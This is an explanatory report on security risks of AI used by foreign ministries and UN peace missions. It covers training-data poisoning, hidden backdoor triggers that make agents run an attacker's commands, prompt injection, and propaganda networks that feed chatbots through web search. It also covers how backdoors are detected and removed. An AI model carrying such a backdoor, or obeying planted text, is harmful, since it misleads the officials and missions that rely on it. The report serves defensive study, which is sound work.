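# Security Risks of AI in Diplomacy and Peacekeeping: Manipulated Data, State Interference and Safeguards

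## How foreign ministries and peace missions use AI, and who might interfere

Foreign ministries, mediators and United Nations peace missions act on information they gather about conflicts and other governments' intentions. Over the past few years, many of them have started using artificial intelligence (AI) to help with this work. Diplomats use it to summarise reports, translate and draft replies, and peace missions use it to transcribe local radio. A hostile state, or a group it backs, could read the data passing through these systems, corrupt their output or cut off access to them.

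A peace operation is a peacekeeping mission with troops and police, or a civilian political mission, that the UN or a regional body sends to a conflict area. The host state is the country where the mission works, and the mission needs its consent. Contributing countries supply the mission's troops, police or their equipment.

The volume of material helps to explain why foreign ministries use AI to summarize reports. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, US State Department staff produced an average of 6,300 cables (formal written reports from embassies and offices) every day in 2023, more than any one person could read. If a program summarizes them for a desk officer, anyone who can influence the program has some influence over what the officer believes about, say, a border dispute, without forging a cable.

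Information leads to action more directly in a peace mission than in a foreign ministry. The Secretary-General's annual report on peacekeeping, *Implementation of the recommendations of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2025), credits the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with responding to 832 early warning alerts in two eastern provinces during the reporting period. Such alerts signal or forecast that violence is likely at a given place and time. The UN does not attribute them to AI, but they show how directly a signal can move troops, and a patrol sent to one village is unavailable to others.

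### AI in foreign ministries

The system with the fullest public record is StateChat, an internal chatbot that the State Department launched in 2024. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it grew from 150 testers to 8,000 over a five-month trial, and had more than 62,000 users in June 2026, out of a workforce of about 80,000. A US government fund that put $18.2 million into the project advertises 98 percent adoption. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* explains that this is the share of US diplomatic posts that have taken up the tool. A little over three quarters of staff use it.

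The department cleared StateChat for "sensitive but unclassified" data, a broad category below formal secrecy. It covers much of an embassy's ordinary work, which would interest a foreign intelligence service. Staff use the chatbot for research, drafting and navigating internal rules. In June 2025, Reuters reported in *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job panels* (2025) that StateChat, which then ran on technology from Palantir and Microsoft, would also help choose members of the panels that decide on promotions.

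The U.S. Department of State's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes more than 120 other projects on the same platform as the chatbot, including crisis-management tools for life-threatening situations. Once authorised, builders could work with live data from the start. Sharing a platform saves money and makes oversight easier, but a flaw in it could affect many tools at once.

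The model behind a ministry's AI tool can also change. In 2026 the US State Department moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 because President Trump had ordered an immediate stop to the use of Claude, as TechRadar reported in *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available*. The switch caused initial problems.

Other ministries have begun with narrower tools. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, the former diplomat Pavel Slunkin (2025) describes a British Foreign Office triage tool that drafts replies to routine consular emails about lost passports or marriage documents, which officers then approve or edit. In 2024, Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokesperson that delivers official statements on consular matters. The British tool is at risk because it handles emails from the public, so outsiders can send it any text they like.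 The Ukrainian avatar takes no questions in Slunkin's account, and the obvious danger is that someone could make a convincing copy of it.

Slunkin wants the State Department to go much further and build one internal system that combines data from its embassies and its regional, consular, archival and financial bureaus. Slunkin also proposes using models to rehearse negotiations, drawing on decades of cables and National Security Council memos. Such a system could speed up the department's work, but it would also hold in one place information that a rival intelligence service now has to collect piece by piece, including negotiators' fallback positions.

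Some diplomats also use public chatbots unofficially. In 2023 Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy, described using ChatGPT to write talking points during an OECD meeting in Spain. He judged them "close enough to be scary" compared with the State Department's own. The department had no chatbot to offer staff at the time. Slunkin does not say how many diplomats do the same, and a count would be hard to get because people seldom volunteer that they use a tool they are unsure about.

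Staff can remain unsure of the rules even after a ministry provides an approved AI tool. Kelly Fletcher, the US State Department's chief information officer, told Government Executive (2025) that staff were still asking whether they were allowed to use StateChat when it already had 45,000 to 50,000 users. When diplomats use a public AI service instead, their questions go to a private company's servers, outside the ministry's controls and logs.

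### AI in peace operations and mediation

The UN's main platform for mission data is Unite Aware, which it launched in February 2017 and piloted in the Central African Republic in 2018 and 2019. The platform combines tools that used to be separate, including patrol plans, maps, dashboards and Sage (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise), a database in which staff log incidents and activities. By late 2025 the missions in Cyprus, the Central African Republic and South Sudan had it, and the UN planned to add those in Kosovo, Abyei and Western Sahara by the end of that year. The Cyprus mission also uses camera feeds from the buffer zone. The UN budgeted $876,376 for the two-year project that rolled the platform out, about a twentieth of what the fund put into StateChat, though the two sums cover different work because Unite Aware's software already existed.

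Unite Aware is mostly a database with maps, and the UN's descriptions of it mention little AI, but AI tools for forecasting or summarising need records like the ones it holds. *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), a paper from the Challenges Forum, an international partnership on peace operations, describes considerable promise in applying AI to missions' large and unusual datasets. It also lists inconsistent data entry, weak data governance and mismatched data structures as obstacles. These are security problems too, because a false entry is harder to notice when honest entries are already patchy.

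Unite Wave, an AI tool, records radio broadcasts in several languages in the Central African Republic, the DR Congo and Lebanon, transcribes and translates them, and lets analysts search the results. Many people in these places depend on radio, and in South Sudan, 85 percent of those surveyed in 2025 listened to the UN mission's own station. The UN is building a companion platform for social media. According to UN Peacekeeping, it will collect raw data from networks such as X so that missions can identify false claims and hate speech and the people spreading them.

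Mediators also use AI to consult large numbers of people. In an AI-assisted dialogue, hundreds of people or more answer open questions by phone or computer, often in their own dialect, and software groups the answers so that the mediator can see within minutes where people agree and disagree. UN envoys tried this with Yemenis and Libyans in 2020. Secretary-General António Guterres has told the Security Council that such technology could let mediators reach thousands of people, as Yeni Şafak reported in *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The method lets people other than the negotiators take part in a peace process, but mediators need to know that participants are who they say they are, since a state might try to use a few hundred phones to pose as members of the public.

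These uses of AI are still at an early stage. In its latest report, the General Assembly's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations asked UN staff to explore and report on the potential use of AI to keep personnel safe, including the risks and opportunities (United Nations, 2026). Missions are therefore choosing AI tools while still writing the rules for using them.

### How the systems work

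A language model is an AI system that writes, summarises, translates and answers questions after training on large amounts of text. Inside it are billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. In training, the developer's software runs through a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and the software then compares this forecast with the fragment that actually follows. The penalty for each guess is

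penalty = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct fragment. A model that gave it 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments.

The first round of training does not test whether a sentence is true. If a false claim about a ceasefire appears often enough in the training data, the model can most easily lower its training penalty by reproducing it. In a second round, people or other models rate whole answers, which makes the model more helpful and more careful. The developer then usually fixes the parameters, so the model has no information about later events. Its answers also do not show which pages shaped them. Data poisoning exploits these properties by placing false or crafted material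 in the training data.

Retrieval gets round the age of the training data by giving a model documents or web pages to read at the moment it answers. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Software cuts the ministry's files into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way.
3. It picks the handful of passages whose numbers lie closest to those of the question.
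4. It pastes them in front of the question, and the model writes an answer from the whole.

Step three ranks documents by their resemblance to the question, so a planted document that closely matches a likely question can rank above a reliable one that is worded differently. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as searching files or sending messages. The model writes a request, such as a mailbox search. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues, perhaps with another request. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. If a chatbot is misled, it produces a bad paragraph for a person to read, but an agent with access to email could send that paragraph, or the files behind it, to someone else.

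All of these uses share a weakness because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's question, retrieved passages and tool results as a single stream of text. A trained model strongly tends to treat some parts as instructions and others as material, but training does not strictly separate the two. Prompt injection is text in a document or message that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction.

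A radio monitor such as Unite Wave uses a chain of models. The first transcribes speech, the next translates the text, and analysis comes last. An early mistake carries through to the analyst, who sees a clean sentence in English or French. Speech and translation models do best in languages with plenty of recordings and text, and Slunkin cautions that machine translation of rarer languages still needs closer oversight. Sango, which most people in the Central African Republic speak, has far fewer recordings and much less text than French. So the output is likely to be weakest in some of the languages where a mission most needs it and where the fewest people at headquarters could catch an error.

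### Three kinds of harm

Security engineers sort attacks by whether the attacker reads information, alters it, or stops its owner from using it. AI changes each kind of attack differently.

State-backed hackers have been reading ministries' files for decades, and AI use creates a new kind of record for them to read. A chatbot's log shows what officials asked, in what order, and what worried them. If a diplomat asks for the weak points in a fallback offer, anyone who can read the log learns that a fallback exists, even though it may not appear in any cable.

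Alteration is harder to detect than theft. Theft leaves the ministry's own information intact, but a successful alteration leaves everyone working from false information. If someone deleted a dozen incidents from a mission's database, or broadcast staged radio reports of calm, the dashboard would show a quiet district, and staff could not tell from the dashboard that the calm was false. Even a small change may be enough, such as slightly reordering a list of hotspots on a morning when a commander has two patrols to send.

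Denial of service is the most visible of the three, since staff notice at once when a system goes dark. It does the most harm where staff have fallen out of practice at doing the work by hand or are now too few to do it. An attacker can jam a signal such as satellite positioning, but a political order can also cut off a system. The directive that removed Claude from StateChat was a government's decision about its own supplier, not an attack, yet it shows how quickly users can lose access to a model. In the *8th A4P+ Progress Report* (2026) on United Nations peacekeeping reforms, the UN's peacekeeping department describes the missions in the DR Congo and Lebanon as grappling with the loss of traditional surveillance assets. In response, the department is training staff to assess threats more independently.

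### Why a peace mission is an unusual target

A foreign ministry knows roughly who its adversaries are, and they are outside the ministry. It vets its own staff and owns or rents its own computers. Almost none of this is true of a peace mission.

A peace mission works on the territory of a government that can ask it to leave. The Special Committee's 2026 report tied effective peacekeeping to respect for the host country's consent and sovereignty. It also stressed that drones need authorisation and clearance from the host state, and that host countries should be consulted on new technology. These are reasonable requests from a sovereign country, but they give the host government a say over what the mission can see, and sometimes that government is a party to the fighting. In South Sudan the UN has used Unite Aware chiefly to plan patrols and manage their approval with national authorities,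 while pressing the same government to cease hostilities. The authorities can therefore learn in advance where peacekeepers intend to go through the approval process itself, without hacking the system.

Pressure can also be more direct. The Secretary-General's 2025 account lists blocked patrol routes, denial of access, temporary detention of staff and confiscation of UN-owned equipment. A seized laptop or radio can expose sensitive information as well as leave a mission short of equipment.

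Staffing is another difference. In October 2025 over 61,000 peacekeepers from 117 countries were serving in 11 missions, though funding shortages have since sent thousands home, as WAM reported in *UN Chief calls for peace operations overhaul amid global crises* (2026). Each contributing country selects its own soldiers and police, and no common security clearance covers them all. The vetting described in UN documents mostly serves other purposes. The UN human rights office, for instance, advises countries on setting up their own human rights screening. An officer may therefore have legitimate access to a mission's incident database and also owe duties to a national army with its own interest in the conflict. Very few will abuse that position, but the UN has no shared procedure for finding out who might.

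Much of the equipment also belongs to the contributing countries. A contingent can bring its own vehicles, radios and drones, with the software they run on, and some contingents send the data they collect to their own capitals for processing. The AI systems tend to come from other sources. The Challenges Forum points out that tailored tools for UN missions have often come from partnerships with large Western technology companies, and that some of these partnerships involved sharing data with defence contractors. A host government that distrusts those companies' home countries can cite these ties, sincerely or not, as a reason to refuse a monitoring tool.

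A peace mission answers to the Security Council, whose members may back opposing sides in the conflict. In his 2025 account, the Secretary-General openly acknowledges a lack of unity in the Council. A Council member helps write the mission's mandate and receives its reports, and the same state may arm one of the parties, supply a contingent or be home to the company that runs the mission's cloud service. Unlike a ministry, which tries to keep adversaries out, a mission may have to share its information with states that would gain from distorting it.

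Tight budgets make all of these problems worse. After emergency cuts, the spending ceilings of the three largest missions, in South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the DR Congo, were about 15 percent below their approved budgets for 2025/26. Tools that are supposed to replace analysts look attractive under such conditions, and the posts of the people who would check the tools' output are among the easier ones to cut.

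### Points of attack

| Point of attack | Who can reach it | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Text from which a model learns | Anyone who publishes where developers collect data | Lasting bias, or hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off |
| Web pages, emails and files that a model reads when it answers | Site owners, propagandists, anyone who can write to the ministry | Slanted answers; instructions that the model wrongly obeys |
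| Accounts, servers and chatbot logs | Foreign intelligence services, insiders | Reading cables, drafts and officials' questions |
| Incident databases, radio and field sensors | Armed groups, the host state, mission staff who enter data | Hiding an attack, or drawing patrols to the wrong place |
| Online dialogues and officials' voices or images | States or groups with fake accounts and AI-generated media | Posing as public opinion or as an official |
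| Drones, satellite links and freedom of movement | The host state, armed groups with jammers | Blinding the mission |
| Contingents' own equipment | The contributing country | Reading mission data in its capital |
| The model or cloud service itself | The supplier and its home government | Access to data, or leverage through the threat of withdrawal |

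## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker can influence a ministry's AI tool without breaking into the ministry. The attacker plants documents where developers collect training data, usually on the open web. A developer's software copies those pages along with billions of others, discards some as junk and trains the model on the rest. If several hundred pages contain a rare phrase followed by the same odd text, the model learns to produce that text whenever the phrase appears. Every customer who receives the model also receives this planted association.

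The effect of poisoning depends on what the documents contain. Some poisoning causes the model to make more mistakes on every subject. A targeted false claim changes the model's answers on only one subject, such as which side broke a ceasefire. A backdoor has no visible effect until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in the text, and then it causes a particular behaviour.

Developers and buyers usually test a model by scoring its answers to a fixed list of questions. Poisoning that makes the model worse overall lowers the score, but a false claim about a ceasefire goes unnoticed unless a tester asks about that ceasefire and has the right answer. A backdoor shows up only if a tester types the trigger. A model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 word fragments, which allows 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, triggers of three fragments. A machine that tried a million of them every second would need about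 32 years to try them all.

### How planted text reaches a training set

For years, researchers studied the effects of poisoned data on the assumption that an attacker could get it into a model's training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption on ten image datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Such a dataset is often just a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When an owner stops paying for an address, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures to later users. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 percent of a dataset of about 400 million images, or about 40,000 pictures. They bought a few lapsed addresses, served nothing harmful, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

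Text datasets have a related weakness. Many language models learn from periodic copies of Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Carlini and colleagues found they could predict when the copying software would reach a given article. A false edit made just before that moment would stay in the copy even after volunteers had removed it from the site.

The researchers also checked two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used lapsed addresses to poison them, and found none. Six of the ten datasets later adopted integrity checks, which compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such fingerprints.

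Comment sections offer another way in, since they let strangers add text to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They found comment systems on 3.4 percent of the pages in a large web crawl. About 71.9 percent of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those got through the developer's filters:

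0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one page in 750. At that rate, planted comments across the whole crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The researchers worked on stored pages and never posted to live sites, so spam defences could make the true figure lower.

### How few documents are enough

Until 2025, researchers mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, poisoned 0.1 percent of the data. By that measure, larger models look safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents. A model with 13 billion parameters might learn from 260 billion fragments of text, and poisoning 0.1 percent of them would take roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in later experiments.

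In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the share of poisoned documents in the training data hardly matters for simple backdoors. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random fragments. They were trying to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

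They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which builds on the training penalty:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln(*p*))

Here *p* is the probability of each fragment in the output, and the average runs over all the fragments. If every fragment has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every probability is 0.01, it is 100. Fluent text therefore has lower perplexity than random text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

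With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

The finding has limits. Anthropic explained that the team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure straight after the first round of training, and that earlier work had found it harder to make models bypass safety rules or plant flaws in code. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoors survived the second round of training. In a side experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic also argued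 that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, because someone who can place one page can always make it longer.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hidden trigger survives later training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the web text from which they trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data to act as AI agents that could run commands on a computer. They counted a request as a success if the trigger made the agent run a command of the attacker's choosing at least once in 32 attempts.

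One trigger was an ordinary file path that contained a company's name. It worked on 92.7 percent of requests in the largest agent and 13.1 percent in the smallest, so the larger models were more vulnerable. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked on 10.5 percent of requests in the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general ability tests (58.5 against 58.3 percent), so a buyer could not have detected the poisoning from those tests.

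These agents needed far more poisoned documents than the models that produced gibberish. In Hu and colleagues' setup, 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents. When they cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, in a single run. So 250 documents can make an unfinished model produce gibberish, but neither experiment shows that they can make a finished agent do something harmful.

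Targeted false claims seem to fade more than backdoors with further training. Graf and colleagues added comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. After the first round of training, the largest model preferred the favoured name in 71.5 percent of comparisons, against 52.5 percent for a clean model. After the second round, the gap fell from 19 points to 2.6. Larger models kept less of the effect in this study, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Backdoors probably last longer because the second round contains many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general preference, but never includes the trigger. A state that wants to slant answers about a war may do better to plant pages for chatbots to find through live search, as Russian site networks do.

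### Archives, conflict records and small languages

No one has publicly documented the poisoning of a model that a foreign ministry or peace mission built or adapted. Still, the US National Security Agency and its partners name deliberately poisoned data as a core danger, according to Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards*. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *What Should We Know About AI Risks?* lists "faulty training" among five main risks in a chapter on protecting classified information, but its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016 after Twitter users fed it abuse. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because a working backdoor gives no sign until someone uses it and ministries seldom publish audits of their models.

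A diplomatic archive becomes training data if a ministry uses it to adapt a model, as it might for the negotiation rehearsals that Slunkin proposes. Staff can fix a false cable by deleting it if the model only retrieves cables, but deleting the file does not change a model that has already trained on it.

The closest experiment suggests that an archive's size would not protect it. Souly and colleagues also adapted an already trained model with 8 billion parameters, mixing between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples with poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean ones barely changed it. They got a similar result when they adapted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. State Department staff wrote cables at a rate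 of about 2.3 million a year in 2023, and a few hundred crafted ones would be hard to spot among that many.

Applying that experiment's result to a real archive is an inference. The poisoned examples were neat question-and-answer pairs, unlike cables, and an attacker would find it much harder to get text into an embassy's files than onto a website. An insider could do it, and a foreign government might manage it without one, because embassies report at length what officials and newspapers tell them. If a government repeats the same untrue account to twenty embassies, the account may enter the archive in twenty cables, each correctly marking it as a claim. Nobody has publicly tested whether a model trained on those cables would learn the account without learning that it was only a claim.

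False entries in conflict-event records can also mislead early warning tools, which often learn from tables of the date, place and type of past incidents. Suppose the records show 200 roadblocks by an armed group, and an attack followed 40 of them within a month. The tool would put the risk of attack after a roadblock at 20 percent. If someone adds 100 invented roadblocks with no attack afterwards, the estimate drops to 40 in 300, or 13 percent, and a mission that sends patrols only when the risk reaches 15 percent would keep its soldiers at base.

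In this example, the share of false entries matters. The same 100 false entries among 20,000 genuine roadblocks would barely change the estimate, so the near-constant number from the language-model experiments may not apply to simple forecasting tools. But local datasets on a single conflict are often small, so a modest number of false entries could still distort them. The closest tests come from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that planted backdoors in models that detect malicious PDF files and hostile network traffic. Those models are also warning systems, but the attack on conflict records is still an inference.

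Low-resource languages have little text online, and a few news, religious and encyclopedia sites may supply most of a model's training text in them. Graf and colleagues argue that an attacker could more easily saturate such a language with planted text, but they did not test this. Their estimate of one page in 750 does not cover these languages, because their filters kept only English pages. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that when developers publish their training data, an attacker can see which languages it covers thinly.

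According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), attackers can poison data in a low-resource language to change a model's output in other languages, and existing defences work worst for low-resource languages. Poisoned data in Sango or Nuer might therefore also affect a model's output in French or English. That specific case is untested, as is any effect on the transcription and translation models behind a tool like Unite Wave.

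### Finding and removing a backdoor

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2019. Research teams received a mix of clean and poisoned models and had to identify the poisoned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power but did better as the models grew.

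Reliable backdoors were much easier to find than unreliable ones. In one round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, some of the same detectors did little better than guessing. That is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models the weaker triggers reduced accuracy only slightly. Still, a state might be content with a weak trigger, because one that works one time in five will work often if hundreds of officials use the model every day.

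Several newer methods look for traces that poisoning leaves behind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on poisoned models' tendency to reproduce the text used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally open a conversation, collects the output, and checks suspicious phrases for the effects of a trigger. Triggers are also often imprecise, which helps the scanner because part of a phrase may be enough to set off the behaviour. This makes the search much shorter than the 32 years of blind guessing.

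*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and cautions that varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to trace. Broad triggers are even harder to trace. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 short samples from that model touched on the subject.

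Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, without running the models. But an attacker who knows the method can train against it. In eight models Khilar trained this way, the trigger still stood out somewhere in the parameters, though the method no longer ranked it first overall. *Can Open Be Too Open?* cites earlier work showing that an attacker could in principle plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the model.

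Backdoors are harder to remove than to detect. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) planted backdoors in models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. Training the models against their bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the exact trigger, which hid the backdoor better. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance, or be sure that it is gone.

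*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. It identified internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly, and switching off certain features could stop the model from changing language. However, the features that best detected the trigger did not always control the response, so finding a backdoor this way does not automatically provide a means of disabling it.

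Many ministries could not use these tools on their own systems, because Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method both need the model's files, and suppliers of commercial models normally offer only a connection to their servers. The State Department can test the answers of the OpenAI model behind StateChat, but unless OpenAI shares the files, it has to rely on the company to look for backdoors. It also has to trust the company not to build in a slant of its own.

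Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an AI agent does, whatever the cause of its behaviour. A ministry can restrict an agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment and require a person to approve risky actions. These checks work because software can stop an agent's command before it runs. But if a poisoned model leaves a paragraph out of its summary of a cable, there is no command to stop, and only a reader who checks the original can catch the omission.

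## State propaganda that AI systems find and repeat

A chatbot with web search can repeat a state's false claim even if the claim was never in its training data. It turns the user's question into a few search queries and writes an answer from some of the pages they return, usually with links. A government that wants to influence the answer can publish pages that match the questions it expects people to ask, either directly or through a proxy whose sites look like ordinary local news.

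Planting propaganda on the web for AI systems to find is cheaper and quicker than poisoning training data, which requires getting text past a developer's filters and then waiting for the next model. In *AI Manipulation*, Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos describes planting propaganda this way as an attack that works on the live web without touching the model. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) picked 56 topics with little reliable coverage, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted pages turned up in 31 percent of 504 answers, and the whole study cost $1,080.

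Propaganda that a chatbot finds by searching is also easier to counter than propaganda it learned in training. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a company can block an offending site from its chatbot's searches, but has to retrain a model to remove what it has already learned. Better pages can also displace the planted ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that some chatbots began giving correct answers within days, often citing its articles, while others kept giving wrong ones.

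Blocking sites may not be enough, however. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites, tested a list of 191 blocked sites on Anthropic's Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of 34 answers without the list, and behind only one with it. Yet a similar number of answers agreed with the contested claim, 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the likely explanation is that other sites carry the same claims.

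### The Pravda network

The best-documented case is a network of pro-Russian sites called Pravda, the Russian word for "truth". It is separate from Pravda.ru, an older Russian news site. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024, calling it Portal Kombat, and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that about 150 Pravda sites targeted 49 countries in dozens of languages, including Irish and Finnish. Some were aimed at Niger, Burkina Faso and Taiwan. The network copies and translates Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators, and writes no news of its own. The American Sunlight Project estimated in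 *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. NewsGuard found that one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. But the sites are easy for software to read. DFRLab found that the English-language site publishes a directory of its pages, which helps automated crawlers copy them. By November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use for training, held about 40,000 of the site's pages, up from 37 a year earlier.

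Researchers therefore suspect that the network's real audience is AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, encouraged this suspicion when he told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." But Dougan is known for other fake news sites, and NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs Pravda. The other evidence is also circumstantial, since a contractor paid per article might also produce millions of pages that nobody reads. The American Sunlight Project wrote only that the network "appears" to be set up to flood language models.

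The Pravda network's material reaches chatbots and their users, whatever its operators intend. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Pravda links in Wikipedia's source lists, fact-checking notes on X and chatbot answers. In the last three months of 2025, Claude supplied almost a tenth of the click-throughs to News Pravda, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*.

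### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34 percent repeated the claim, 48 percent debunked it and 18 percent did neither. For example, six chatbots stated as fact that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app, which had never been available in Ukraine.

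NewsGuard also regularly tests chatbots on false news claims from all sources. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the false information rate rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. Over the same year, The Decoder reported, refusals to answer fell from 31 percent to zero as chatbots gained web search. Excluding refusals, the rate rose from 26 percent (18 of 69) to 35 percent, so about half of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they used to decline. The rate was still above 28 percent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

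*Talking points*, a study by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, counted how often chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources, whether or not they repeated a false claim. The study put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots, each in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18 percent cited such a source. The share was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for requests that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network.

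*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much lower rates. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each in both Britain and Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was unverified. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard does count an answer as misinformation if its only safeguard is a caveat urging caution. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, having launched a service to protect AI models from foreign propaganda four days after publishing its audit (NewsGuard, 2025).

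In a more recent test, Demos checked how five models handled 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner mercenaries. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 percent of answers either treated the group's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims.

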